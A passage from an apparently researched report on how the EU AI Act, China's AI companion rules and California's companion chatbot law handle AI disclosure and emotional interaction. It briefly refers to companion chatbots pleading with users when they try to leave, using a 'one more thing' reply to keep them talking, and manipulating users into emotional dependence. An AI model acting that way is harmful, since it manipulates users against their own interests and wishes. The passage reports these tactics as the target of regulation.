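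Article 50's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI already applies, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* says that the duty covers voice assistants, avatars and humanoid robots as well as chatbots, and that people must be told by their first interaction at the latest. The July regulation gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic content, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that it did not postpone the duty to tell people about the AI.

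#### China

China's measures most directly address the evidence on pleas and farewells. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that users must have convenient ways to leave, such as an on-screen control, a voice command or a keyword. The service must then stop promptly and may not keep the user talking. This seems to rule out both pleading replies and the "one more thing" reply.

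The measures also forbid providers from making users emotionally dependent or manipulating their emotions to push them into harmful decisions. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that the content is AI-generated and show a notice after every two hours of continuous use. Providers must offer an easy way to complain and, where possible, warn users before closing a service.

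However, the measures exclude customer service, work assistants and question-answering services, where over-reliance on wrong facts is the more likely problem. Fines under the measures themselves are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is little for a large company, though the authorities can order a provider to stop the service. China's internet regulator has separately consulted on rules for digital virtual humans, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026).

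#### California

California's law defines companion chatbots partly by their form. The definition, quoted in Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol* (2025), covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features". It excludes chatbots used only for customer service or business operations.

*California § 22602* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a clear notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. An obviously artificial companion that pleads with its users could therefore comply without notifying adults. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, according to the legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading* (2025). Annual reporting begins in July 2027 (Bass, Berry & Sims). A bill to amend the disclosure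 section, *CA SB300* (LegiScan), was before the Assembly's appropriations committee in July 2026.
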